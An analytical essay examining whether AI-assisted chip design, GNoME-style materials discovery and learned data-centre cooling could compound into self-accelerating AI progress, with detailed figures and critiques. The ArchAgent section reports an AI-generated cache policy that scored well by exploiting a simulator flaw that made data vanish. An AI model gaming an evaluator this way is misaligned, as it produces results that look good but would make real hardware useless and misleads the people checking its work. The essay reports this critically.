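- A change to some Verilog code removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. Google included the new circuit in a forthcoming TPU after checking that it still gave correct results.

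Only the last of these is chip design, and it's the only one for which Google gave no figure. The faster training kernel does create a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helped make Gemini cheaper to train. Nobody has published how much a 1% saving improves the next version of AlphaEvolve, but the effect must be tiny, and AlphaEvolve can't make the same saving twice.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to optimize its next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). AlphaEvolve had also cut unnecessary storage writes in Google's Spanner database by 20% and suggested compiler changes that shrank software by nearly 9%. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used it to make its lithography software several times as fast. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to other businesses through its cloud service, so some of these benefits will reach competitors.

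AlphaEvolve works on circuits, but it is a general system. Google DeepMind also applied it to more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it improved on the best known solution in 20% of them.

### ArchAgent and diminishing returns

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain et al., 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design replacement policies for a processor's cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. When the cache is full, the replacement policy determines which data to remove to make room for new data. ArchAgent rewrites the policy's code, tests each version in the ChampSim simulator and measures how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle.

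A follow-up paper, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), tackled prefetching, which means loading data into the cache before the processor needs it. The table shows by how much each design beat the best earlier one.

| Task | Gain in instructions per tick | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Cache replacement, Google's data-centre programs | 5.3% | 2 days |
| Cache replacement, SPEC 2006 test programs | 0.9% | 18 days |
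| Prefetching, 2026 championship | 0.3% | Up to 2 months |

The gains are smallest on the tasks people had already worked on most. Researchers had competed on SPEC 2006 for years, and Gupta and colleagues note that their winning margins were shrinking too. Few had designed policies for Google's programs, and the best policy for SPEC 2006 made a simulated processor run them 9.5% slower than a simple rule that throws out whatever has gone unused for longest. ArchAgent's 5.3% gain was therefore over policies poorly suited to the task. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so the table can't show exactly how fast returns diminish.

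Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent achieved its SPEC gains three to five times as fast as human designers had, based on what the designers of earlier policies told them about their own work. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which are well behind current models.

Slow simulation limits how many designs ArchAgent can try. Evaluating one change to a prefetcher can take 12 hours or more, and Gonzalez and colleagues blame slow simulation for their small gains on multicore processors. Faster processors would let ArchAgent test more designs, which is the kind of feedback that the third premise requires. But this feedback looks weak, because the prefetching search went through more than 12,000 designs to gain 0.3%. A 5% faster processor would allow about 600 more in the same time, and these would probably add almost nothing.

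People also had to check the results. One early policy appeared to beat the best human design by 3% to 4%, but it had exploited a flaw in ChampSim that made some data vanish instead of being saved, which would make a real processor useless. AlphaChip's proxy cost caused a milder version of this problem. Sagar Karandikar, one of ArchAgent's designers, told Tom's Hardware that there was "still a lot of human guidance" in the project.

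These are simulated results for general-purpose processors, so even the 5.3% gain would affect AI training only indirectly.

### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a better test because it is a real AI chip designed partly with the company's own general models. Broadcom helped OpenAI turn the design into manufacturable silicon. The chip runs finished models and isn't meant for training.

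In June, OpenAI (2026) said only that its models had sped up parts of the chip's design and optimization. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that engineers had used the models to explore different ways of building parts of the chip, shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and checking, and improve the arithmetic circuits.

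At Hot Chips, an annual industry conference, OpenAI reported that AI had improved a 16-bit multiplication circuit by 56% and made the matrix unit 10% smaller (ServeTheHome, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) adds that AI cut the area of the SIMD units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 8%.

The 56% figure is hard to interpret because ServeTheHome doesn't specify whether it refers to power, performance or area. Even if it refers to area, the percentage saving for the whole chip would be smaller, because a multiplier is only one part of a matrix unit, which is itself only one part of a chip. The baseline is also unclear. ServeTheHome reports a human baseline, while Shan and colleagues mention improvements over "the initial blocks". If the baseline was a first draft, engineers with more time might have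 made some of the same improvements.

Once the Jalapeño chip existed, OpenAI's engineers also used the company's Codex coding agent with GPT-Astra to get three open models running well on it within two months. For selected parts of one model, OpenAI says AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by experts. These speedups are larger than the area savings, but they don't apply to the whole model.

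OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. Shan and colleagues, who checked some runs in OpenAI's laboratory, consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison because both chips use the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. They found the two about equal in output per dollar, although Jalapeño wasn't yet using a technique that should cut its costs considerably. Most of the advantage over Blackwell probably comes from the memory and the architecture, so AI-assisted design shouldn't get all the credit.

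### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says the team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to November 2025. Both figures can be right because they start from different points. ServeTheHome places the architecture concept in late 2024 and counts the nine months from the first RTL, which would date that RTL to about February 2025. The nine-month figure therefore leaves out much of the time people spent deciding what to build.

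The project was fast by either count. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time to design a custom chip from scratch, but notes that Broadcom saves time by reusing its own logic in different customers' chips. Shan and colleagues attribute the speed to AI, heavy spending, sensible design decisions and a very strong team. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months AI saved.

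Manufacturing and deployment are taking longer than the design did. Nine months after tape-out, OpenAI had engineering samples, and a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was still being manufactured. Shan and colleagues expect most of the production to happen at the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out.

OpenAI describes the project as part of a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models, more customers and more revenue for the next round of infrastructure. Much of this feedback is financial, but the models also help design chips that run later models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others for training, so Jalapeño can help train the next model only indirectly, for example by freeing other chips. OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño, which should help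 it keep this advantage.

### Redwood, a chip that has yet to be made

Architect Labs, a Californian start-up, makes the stronger claim that its AI system produced the rest of a chip design in less than two weeks after two human architects drafted a specification (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). The chip, Redwood, is an accelerator for running small models in devices such as robots and drones.

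Redwood exists only on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. An FPGA is good for testing a design but runs it much slower than a custom chip would. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Redwood produced 12.1 tokens a second with a small Qwen3 model, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano produced 28.

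The claim that Redwood beats the Jetson rests on a projection that a version made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process would generate 49 tokens a second using about half the Jetson's power. That speed is roughly what the FPGA version would reach if its clock ran four times as fast. The projection may be reasonable, but Redwood has not yet gone through physical design, where long wires and crowded routing often force engineers to accept a slower clock. Redwood may also face a better competitor by the time it reaches the market, since Nvidia plans to release a new Jetson in the first half of 2027.

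Architect Labs also ran Qwen3 on Redwood and had it look for ways to improve its own operations, and it found several improvements to timing and kernels. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, but *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* rightly calls the experiment much narrower than that phrase suggests. It shows that a model can improve its own operations once. There are no figures on how much the improvements helped or whether a second round would find more.

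### Operating a tool and displacing it

A general model displaces a specialist tool if it does the job itself and engineers stop using the tool. The EDA vendors' agents instead operate the tools on engineers' behalf, and most other agents in chip design also operate conventional software.

Yubeaton and colleagues gave language models a Verilog compiler and a simulator and tested them on CVDP's agent problems. Access to these tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 37% to 43% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 47% to 42%. Clearer step-by-step instructions raised Gemini's score to 48%, and adding two more design tools made no further difference. Gemini often submitted a circuit without testing it. It used the simulator in 27% of its successful runs and 8% of its failures. Simulation may have helped it catch mistakes, or the problems that were easy to simulate may also have been easy to solve.

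AlphaEvolve and ArchAgent depend on conventional software even more, because a simulator or checking program has to score every candidate. A language model could replace that program only if it predicted a circuit's behaviour as reliably as the program calculates it, which takes more than skill at writing circuits. There is little reason to develop that ability when the program already exists.

Specialist tools for placement and routing are also hard to replace. A design like MemPool has millions of cells, and a language model that wrote out a position for each one would be slow and probably inaccurate. Igor Markov, the AlphaChip critic, told Tom's Hardware that he was most optimistic about agents that manage the whole design flow, for instance by recognizing that a run will fail and starting again, but that this helps only if the underlying tools are already decent. He also sees smaller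 time savings in jobs that people still do by hand, such as turning a written description of a chip's power network into a formal one, which used to take a couple of days and now takes a couple of hours.

General models have gone further in displacing specialist language models. A company that wants help with RTL can now use a general model that scores at least as well as specialist models on public tests. Private data may still give a model like ChipNeMo an advantage on its owner's designs.

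A general model could also displace a specialist tool by writing a better one. AI has made one specialist program, Substrate's lithography software, faster. A replacement tool would itself be narrow, and engineers could keep using it without the model that wrote it.

### When the best chip designer is a general system

In all of these projects, except perhaps Redwood, a general system improved something narrow. Architect Labs' system, used for Redwood, is hard to classify. Gemini wrote a scheduling rule and a cache policy, and OpenAI's models shrank a matrix unit. A scheduling rule can save some compute, which Google may then use to train the next Gemini, but it can't produce a better scheduling rule. The loop runs from general AI to narrow improvements and back to general AI, whereas the compounding argument starts with a narrow system and ends with general power.

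This weakens the first premise for the early stages of design, where general models now write RTL and explore architectures. Specialist software is still better at placement and routing, but most of it is conventional algorithms that any chip company can buy. The sixth premise, that the holder can turn compute into general capability, becomes much easier to satisfy because Google and OpenAI already have general models and know how to train better ones.

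A feedback loop that starts from a general system may also be stronger, because the system can improve AI development in more ways. Gemini has already found savings in scheduling, kernels, circuits and compilers, and a better Gemini could do better work in all four at once. The measured savings are still small, and most are one-time gains. Even so, someone worried about AI that speeds up its own development has more reason to watch the general models used in chip design than the layout tools.

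Developers who keep AI narrow for safety are unlikely to create a generally powerful AI by accident when they build a layout tool, but they may fall behind competitors that let general models write their RTL. ChipMATE, a small specialist model, scored nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on one kind of problem, so models like it might limit that disadvantage.

The narrow version of the argument would be more plausible if a specialist system, perhaps Ricursive's, designed better chips than a general model that could call every commercial tool, but nobody has published such a comparison.

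## AI materials discovery and the claims made for GNoME

Better materials can also improve chips. An insulator that conducts heat well, for example, could let manufacturers stack memory directly on a processor without overheating it. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a narrow system for predicting which crystals are stable, had found 2.2 million new crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) lists computer chips first among the technologies that rely on such crystals. A material that made AI chips much better could matter more than cutting a chip's wire length by a few percent. But critics dispute how many of GNoME's crystals are new, and there appears to be no documented case of one being used in a commercial chip.

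### What it means for a crystal to be stable

A crystal counts as stable here if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other crystals. For example, imagine that two elements, A and B, form a known compound AB with an energy of −100 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, measured relative to the pure elements. The atoms in a proposed crystal, A₃B, could instead form AB and pure A. Half the atoms would be in AB at −100 and half in pure A at 0, for an average of −50. If A₃B has an energy of −60, it is stable by 10 meV per atom. If it has an energy of −40, it is unstable and would release 10 meV per atom by breaking up.

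On a graph of energy against the share of B in compounds of elements A and B, the convex hull is the boundary made by joining the lowest points with straight lines so that no known compound lies below it. A material on the hull is stable, and one above it tends to break up, though some, such as diamond, last a long time.

New discoveries can move the hull. If someone finds A₂B at −90, a mixture of A₂B and pure A in the right proportions averages −67.5, so A₃B at −60 is no longer stable. This is why GNoME has two headline numbers. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in the Materials Project, an existing database. When those structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the hull.

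### How GNoME works

GNoME starts from known crystals and swaps some of their elements for similar ones. It can also replace only some of the atoms of an element, which allows many more combinations. These substitutions gave more than a billion candidates. A second method starts with only a chemical formula. If the formula looks promising, the software generates 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

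A graph neural network, the same general type that AlphaChip uses, then predicts each candidate's energy. It treats atoms as nodes and links those that are close together. Ten networks make separate predictions, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the answer is. The best candidates are then evaluated with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that is far slower than the network. The DFT results become training data for the next version of the network, and any stable crystals become starting points for new candidates.

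Merchant and colleagues repeated this cycle six times. The first network, trained on about 69,000 materials, had an average error of 21 meV per atom, and the last had an average error of 11. The share of selected structures that DFT calculations confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to more than 80%. For the formula-only route, it rose from under 3% to 33%.

This is a feedback loop, because each round's discoveries make the next round's search more efficient. The main route went from needing about 17 DFT calculations per stable crystal to about 1.25. But even a perfect network would need one calculation per crystal, so better predictions can save at most another 20% on that route. The network's error also falls as a power law with the amount of data, so each halving of the error requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Merchant and colleagues point out that they can keep generating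 data, unlike developers who train on existing text or images. Generating it takes compute, so faster chips would help.

However, the loop only makes the network better at predicting what DFT will calculate. It doesn't make DFT more accurate, and no step involves a laboratory. DFT plays much the same role here as the proxy cost in the AlphaChip dispute, where designs that scored well were not always good chips.

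### The evidence for GNoME's crystals

Merchant and colleagues compared their list with laboratory results and found that other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. The Materials Project had also added 3,182 compositions since their 2021 starting snapshot. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of these, and the structures in the two databases matched for 91% of those. In calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, 84% of the two-element and three-element crystals were still stable.

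The 736 matches show that GNoME can predict crystals that people later make, but not what share of the 381,000 anyone could make. Chemists choose compounds they expect to form, and nobody has tried to make most of the other predicted crystals.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri asked whether GNoME's predicted compounds were new, credible and useful. They read the first 250 entries in a public selection of about 2,000, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

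Their main objection is to predicted crystals in which similar elements occupy separate, regular positions. GNoME predicts a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in which terbium and samarium each have their own sites. The two metals have the same charge and almost the same size, so at the temperatures needed to make the compound they would almost certainly mix at random over the same sites, giving a blend within a known family of compounds. DFT does not account for this mixing because it models the crystal at absolute zero, where disorder does not help stabilise the structure.

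All ten of the randomly chosen entries had a recognizable relative among known crystals. The sample is small, but if fewer than about three quarters of the whole list had such relatives, ten out of ten would occur less than 5% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri also checked the symmetry of every entry, since separating similar atoms makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry and account for about 34% of its entries. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers about 1% of structures. The symmetry comparison is stronger evidence than the sample of ten because it suggests that unrealistic ordering affects a large part of the list. Such ordering may also inflate Merchant and colleagues' count of 45,500 new structure types.

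Cheetham and Seshadri counted about 41,700 entries, or 11% of the list, that contain promethium, actinium, protactinium, technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Chipmakers will not use most of these radioactive elements.

A compound with a known relative can still be useful. Adding a trace of another element to silicon barely changes its crystal structure, yet the electronics industry depends on doing so. A blend that GNoME describes wrongly could still have a useful property, but somebody would have to discover that property separately. Merchant and colleagues had themselves listed disorder, atomic vibration and the difficulty of making the crystals as open problems, but their abstract claims "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity" without similar caution.

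### The A-Lab robot laboratory

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) published a companion paper in *Nature* on the same day, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. It described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, and originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempts in 17 days. A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project and were cross-checked against a Google DeepMind database, so it did not test GNoME's list as a whole.

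For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five ways to make it. Robots mix the powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Other models compare the resulting pattern with the one expected from the target. If less than half of the product is the target, the software identifies which intermediate compounds formed and tries ingredients that avoid the unhelpful ones. Keeping a record of these reactions can cut the number of recipes left to try by up to 80%. This is another small loop, although most of A-Lab's successes came from the initial recipes.

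Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray data for all 43 claimed compounds, including two that needed human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which atoms that the prediction had placed in order were mixed at random. Several other samples fitted known compounds, or mixtures of them, better than they fitted the target. They argue that anyone who claims a new material has to rule out known ones as well as show a good match with the expected pattern, because different structures can give nearly the same peaks.

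In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They rechecked the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 successes and called four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 out of 57, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

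The correction withdraws the claim that made A-Lab famous, but the remaining result is still useful. A robot can often make an inorganic compound for which it has no recipe, at a rate of about two successes a day. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of such laboratories, still repeats the original claim, crediting A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

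### How often predicted compounds form

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) test this kind of prediction more directly in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 three-element compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable, then melted the elements together with an electric arc. The databases use the same kind of DFT calculation and the same idea of stability as GNoME, although the targets did not come from it.

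Eight compounds formed with ordered structures, two of them in a different arrangement from the one predicted to be most stable. A later literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of the eight. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new by a strict standard. Among the failures, ten samples formed disordered structures related to the predicted crystal, although X-rays could not rule out the predicted order in three of the ten. Eleven separated into other compounds.

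Di Gianluca and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments, with very different success rates:

| Test | Attempted | Formed | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 | Ordered as predicted, at unreported compositions |
| Sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 | No predicted compound formed |
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | Disordered versions and known compounds |
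| Targets from databases | 16 | 7 | Six reportedly known already |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Three known already |

The best result came from a well-understood family of compounds, which were stable by unusually large margins. Small margins are much less reliable. Of the 31 targets that Di Gianluca and colleagues found in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

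Simple checks might improve the success rate considerably. Eleven of the 34 targets were stable according to one database, had a low predicted chance of disorder and passed a test of whether atomic vibrations would pull the structure apart. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues found this pattern after they knew the results, so it still needs to be tested on new targets. If the pattern holds, researchers could apply similar checks to GNoME's list without repeating the slow DFT calculations.

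Newer systems have had related problems. MatterGen, Microsoft's model for generating crystals with requested properties, proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. A laboratory then produced it in a disordered form that chemists had already made in 1971.

### Productivity claims and robot laboratories

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, provides no evidence on whether AI was already speeding up industrial materials research. It reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, but MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

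In January 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) cited the consultancy Cypris for a claim that AI-assisted researchers make 44% more discoveries. This matches the figure in the withdrawn paper and probably comes from it. Cypris also claims that AI could shorten development from 10–20 years to one or two "in some cases".

Investors have put a lot of money into laboratories that combine prediction with robots. Radical AI, whose chief scientist Gerbrand Ceder helped lead the A-Lab project, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day and feeds the results back into its prediction software. Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs are building similar laboratories. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-wrote both the GNoME and A-Lab papers, co-founded Periodic.

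These companies are sensibly trying to fix the main weakness of GNoME's loop, since their models can learn from failed experiments as well as from DFT. But the laboratory's output of 25 alloys a day doesn't show how many of them are better than existing ones. At that rate, making one sample of everything on GNoME's list would take about 42 years.

### From a new compound to an AI chip

A compound made as a powder in the lab needs much more work before it can be used in a chip. Researchers first have to show that it has a useful property, such as carrying heat well while blocking electricity. Chip factories work with films that can be only a few nanometres thick, so engineers must then find a way to deposit the material evenly across a wafer without damaging the layers beneath. They also have to etch it, keep it from contaminating other equipment and test whether it will survive years of heat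 and voltage. After that, they make test chips and set up a pilot production line. They also need a supplier that can provide the ingredients at high purity.

After all this, the foundry can include the material in a manufacturing process. The foundry releases early design rules three years or more before production, so a material that isn't ready by then will probably have to wait for a later process. Three years is therefore a reasonable minimum from a foundry's acceptance of a material to production, not counting the earlier work.

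Hafnium-based insulators are a well-known example from before current AI tools. Intel began selling processors with them in 2007, roughly a decade after chip companies started looking seriously for a replacement for silicon dioxide. Chemists had known about hafnium oxide for much longer, so none of that decade was spent discovering the compound. This also fits Cheetham and Seshadri's view that most materials breakthroughs come from exploring known compounds.

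GNoME's results had been public for less than three years by October 2026, so even an excellent crystal would hardly have had time to reach a chip. The lack of a documented chip using one is therefore weak evidence that the crystals are useless. But without such a chip, materials discovery does not yet support the second premise of the compounding argument, that a gain survives manufacture and yields more compute.

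Some uses could arrive sooner. Aykol (2024), another GNoME co-author, told a conference of the chip-industry association SEMI that the next frontier was fast models of the forces between atoms. GNoME's calculations provide data for training such models, which engineers could use to study materials that factories already handle. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a similar model for their vibration test.

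General language models have also begun to search for chip materials. In *Material Discovery Bench*, the start-up Discovered Materials asked seven of them to find insulators that would carry heat out of stacked chips. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four candidates per run that passed computer checks. Across all seven models, only one candidate had a plausible route to synthesis, and the company is still trying to validate the candidates in its laboratory.

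The third premise, that more compute makes the next round better, also looks weak for materials. Faster chips would let GNoME check more crystals, but it has already predicted far more than laboratories can make. Extra compute would help more if it improved the choice of compounds to try, for instance by modelling disorder, which currently takes too much compute to do for hundreds of thousands of crystals. Even then, each round would have to pass through a factory, with a delay of up to a decade, so the loop would be very slow.

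## Energy savings in data centres and why they have a ceiling

A better program for cooling a data centre can save electricity on the day an operator installs it, while a new chip material may need a decade to reach production. If the operator can't get more power from the grid, it can use the saved electricity to run more chips. The gain is mostly one-time rather than compounding, because the software can only recover electricity that a data centre uses for something other than computing, and the largest AI companies no longer use much that way.

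### How much is left to save

Operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a data centre draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an Amazon Web Services-funded comparison of large operators, gives the example of a PUE of 1.2. For every kilowatt-hour used for computing, such a site uses another 0.2 for cooling, fans, pumps and losses in power distribution. PUE can't fall below 1, because the total includes the power that reaches the computing equipment.

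Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts and has a PUE of 1.10. Its computers get 90.9 megawatts. Without any overhead, they would get all 100, which is 10% more and the most that cutting overhead could achieve.

The table repeats this calculation for other starting points. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages per facility, and Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives the average weighted by size. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives the company's figures.

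| Starting PUE | Where it applies | Power for computers, out of 100 MW | Gain if overhead falls by 20% | Gain if overhead vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | Average facility, 2007 | 40 MW | 14% | 150% |
| 1.52 | Average facility, 2026 | 66 MW | 7% | 52% |
| 1.36 | 2026 average, weighted by size | 74 MW | 6% | 36% |
| 1.09 | Google's fleet, 2026 | 92 MW | 1.7% | 9% |
| 1.04 | Google's best campus, 2026 | 96 MW | 0.8% | 4% |

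Most of the industry's progress came early, from simple measures. Between 2007 and 2014 the average fell from 2.50 to 1.65 as operators separated hot air from cold, let the supply air run warmer and bought more efficient motors. It has fallen only to 1.52 since then, and Donnellan and colleagues attribute most of the later improvement to new buildings. Old buildings are replaced slowly, and more than a quarter of the survey's respondents work in data centres over 15 years old.

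The PUE of Google's fleet fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 at the end of 2012 and 1.09 in 2026. At one site, a refit of the cooling system helped cut first-quarter PUE from 1.22 in 2011 to 1.14 in 2012, reducing the overhead by over a third.

PUE also doesn't measure how efficiently the computers use their power, and fans inside the servers count as computing equipment. An operator who lets the room get warmer can therefore report a lower PUE even though the server fans use more power. Using more water on site for cooling often lowers PUE too, but it takes more from the local water supply.

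### What learned cooling control has saved

The best-known result comes from *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), which describes a test at a working Google data centre. The team trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict the site's future PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could reject settings likely to breach the site's operating limits. The team compared results with the system's recommendations switched on and off.

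The 40% saving applied only to cooling. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15% cut in total overhead, which implies that cooling accounted for about three eighths of the overhead. They didn't publish the site's PUE. If it was 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would have lowered it to about 1.10 and saved 1.6% of the site's electricity.

The evidence for the 40% figure is also thin. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticized the claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. In a follow-up, the AI controlled the cooling directly instead of making recommendations to operators. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* reported average savings of around 30% after some months, a figure that also comes from the company itself.

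Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar system more carefully, though in commercial buildings rather than data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes trials at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the ordinary controller took turns running the cooling plant, a day at a time, for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The cooling plant used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other.

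The ordinary controller was a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned it to prepare for the trial, so the AI might save more at an average plant. The AI saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers, which use a lot of power, could work more efficiently. But its advantage shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was close to its limit and the AI had few options. AI data centres that keep their chips busy may spend much of their time close to that limit.

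Less detail is available about the tests in data centres. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports that cooling energy fell by 14% to 21% in 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with no breach of the safety limits. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20% less energy for supply fans and 4% less water in one pilot region. Fans are only one part of a cooling system, so Meta's fan saving is less than 20% of all cooling energy.

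Together, these results make it likely that learned control can save about 10% to 20% of cooling energy. For Google's fleet, even a 20% cut in all overhead, of which cooling is only part, would give the computers only 1.7% more power from the same supply. As a rough check, Google's PUE has fallen from 1.12 to 1.09 since 2012, which gives the computers 2.8% more power. That gain includes new buildings and every other improvement as well as AI. AI could have contributed more than this suggests if it offset something that raised PUE, such as expansion into hotter places.

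Most published work in this field is far from routine use. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of control methods, mainly from their abstracts. Eighteen used only simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a working facility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from Luo and colleagues as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Operators are cautious about handing over control. In the 2026 Uptime survey, 31% would let a trained AI system adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier.

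### The comparison with chips

The energy efficiency of chips has improved much faster than that of data centre buildings. By Google's own comparisons, reported by RCR Wireless, its data centres deliver over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, and its Ironwood TPU is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first Cloud TPU from 2018. Google's PUE barely changed over those five years, so nearly all the sixfold gain must have come from the equipment and software inside the buildings.

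A sixfold gain in five years is about 43% a year. At that rate, eliminating all of Google's remaining power overhead would equal about three months of progress. Chips also have a physical limit, but it is much further away, so a tool that improves chips can keep producing savings long after a cooling tool no longer can.

The PUE ceiling would stop a loop even if each saving led to another. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.10, a tool that removed a fifth of the remaining overhead every year would give the computers 1.9% more power in the first year, 1.5% in the second and 1.2% in the third. The total gain could never exceed 10%, however long this continued.

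### More electricity from grids and fusion

Gains from producing or delivering more electricity have no such ceiling. A company that doubled its power supply could run twice as many chips, so AI that made electricity much cheaper or easier to get would be worth far more than AI that only reduced cooling costs.

Grid operators must decide how much each power station should produce so that supply meets demand cheaply, no line carries too much current and voltages stay within range. Engineers call the full version of this task the AC optimal power flow problem. Solving it exactly is slow. A neural network can propose an answer quickly, but an answer that breaks a limit needs correcting before use. Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve, its general system for improving code, had helped raise one such network's share of usable answers from 14% to over 88%.

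That is a large improvement in the network, but Google DeepMind doesn't name a grid that uses it or estimate how much electricity it would save. Solving the problem faster might let a grid waste less power or serve more customers with its existing lines, but it wouldn't generate any power, and a data centre would have to compete with everyone else for the extra capacity.

Fusion would be much more valuable, but it is much further off. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained in simulation could control the magnetic coils of an experimental reactor and hold its plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in several shapes. The reactor runs for only a few seconds at a time and was not built to produce electricity.

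Better plasma control would solve only part of the problem. A fusion power station also needs a reliable fuel supply, walls that can survive years of radiation and a plasma that releases much more energy than the plant consumes. The station would then take years to build. No fusion plant has supplied a grid, so AI plasma control has not yet added to the supply of compute.

### When power is the limit

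The case for compounding is stronger at a data centre that has chips it lacks the electricity to run. It can use every watt it saves on cooling to run those chips, without waiting for a new power line.

Efficiency is also worth more to an AI company with a fixed power supply than the money it saves on electricity. Ullah and colleagues point out that studies of cooling control leave out the rebound effect, in which cheaper computing leads people to buy more of it. If a controller cuts the energy and cost of each calculation by 5% and demand then rises by 5%, the site's electricity use falls by only 0.25%. This saves little energy, but it lets a company with a fixed power supply do about 5% more computing.

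It is less clear how often power is the limit in 2026. About a third of the operators in the Uptime survey said their management was very concerned about power availability. But concern hadn't risen since 2025, and Donnellan and colleagues think most respondents have enough power for their near-term plans. Most of the surveyed facilities aren't dedicated to AI, so the survey may understate the problem for companies that run dedicated AI data centres.

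Google's electricity use shows that power has not stopped the largest companies from expanding. Its data centres used 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, 38.4% more than the year before, according to S&P Global (2026). All of its remaining overhead comes to about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year, less than a third of that increase. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's data centres are becoming more efficient but its AI infrastructure is growing even faster.

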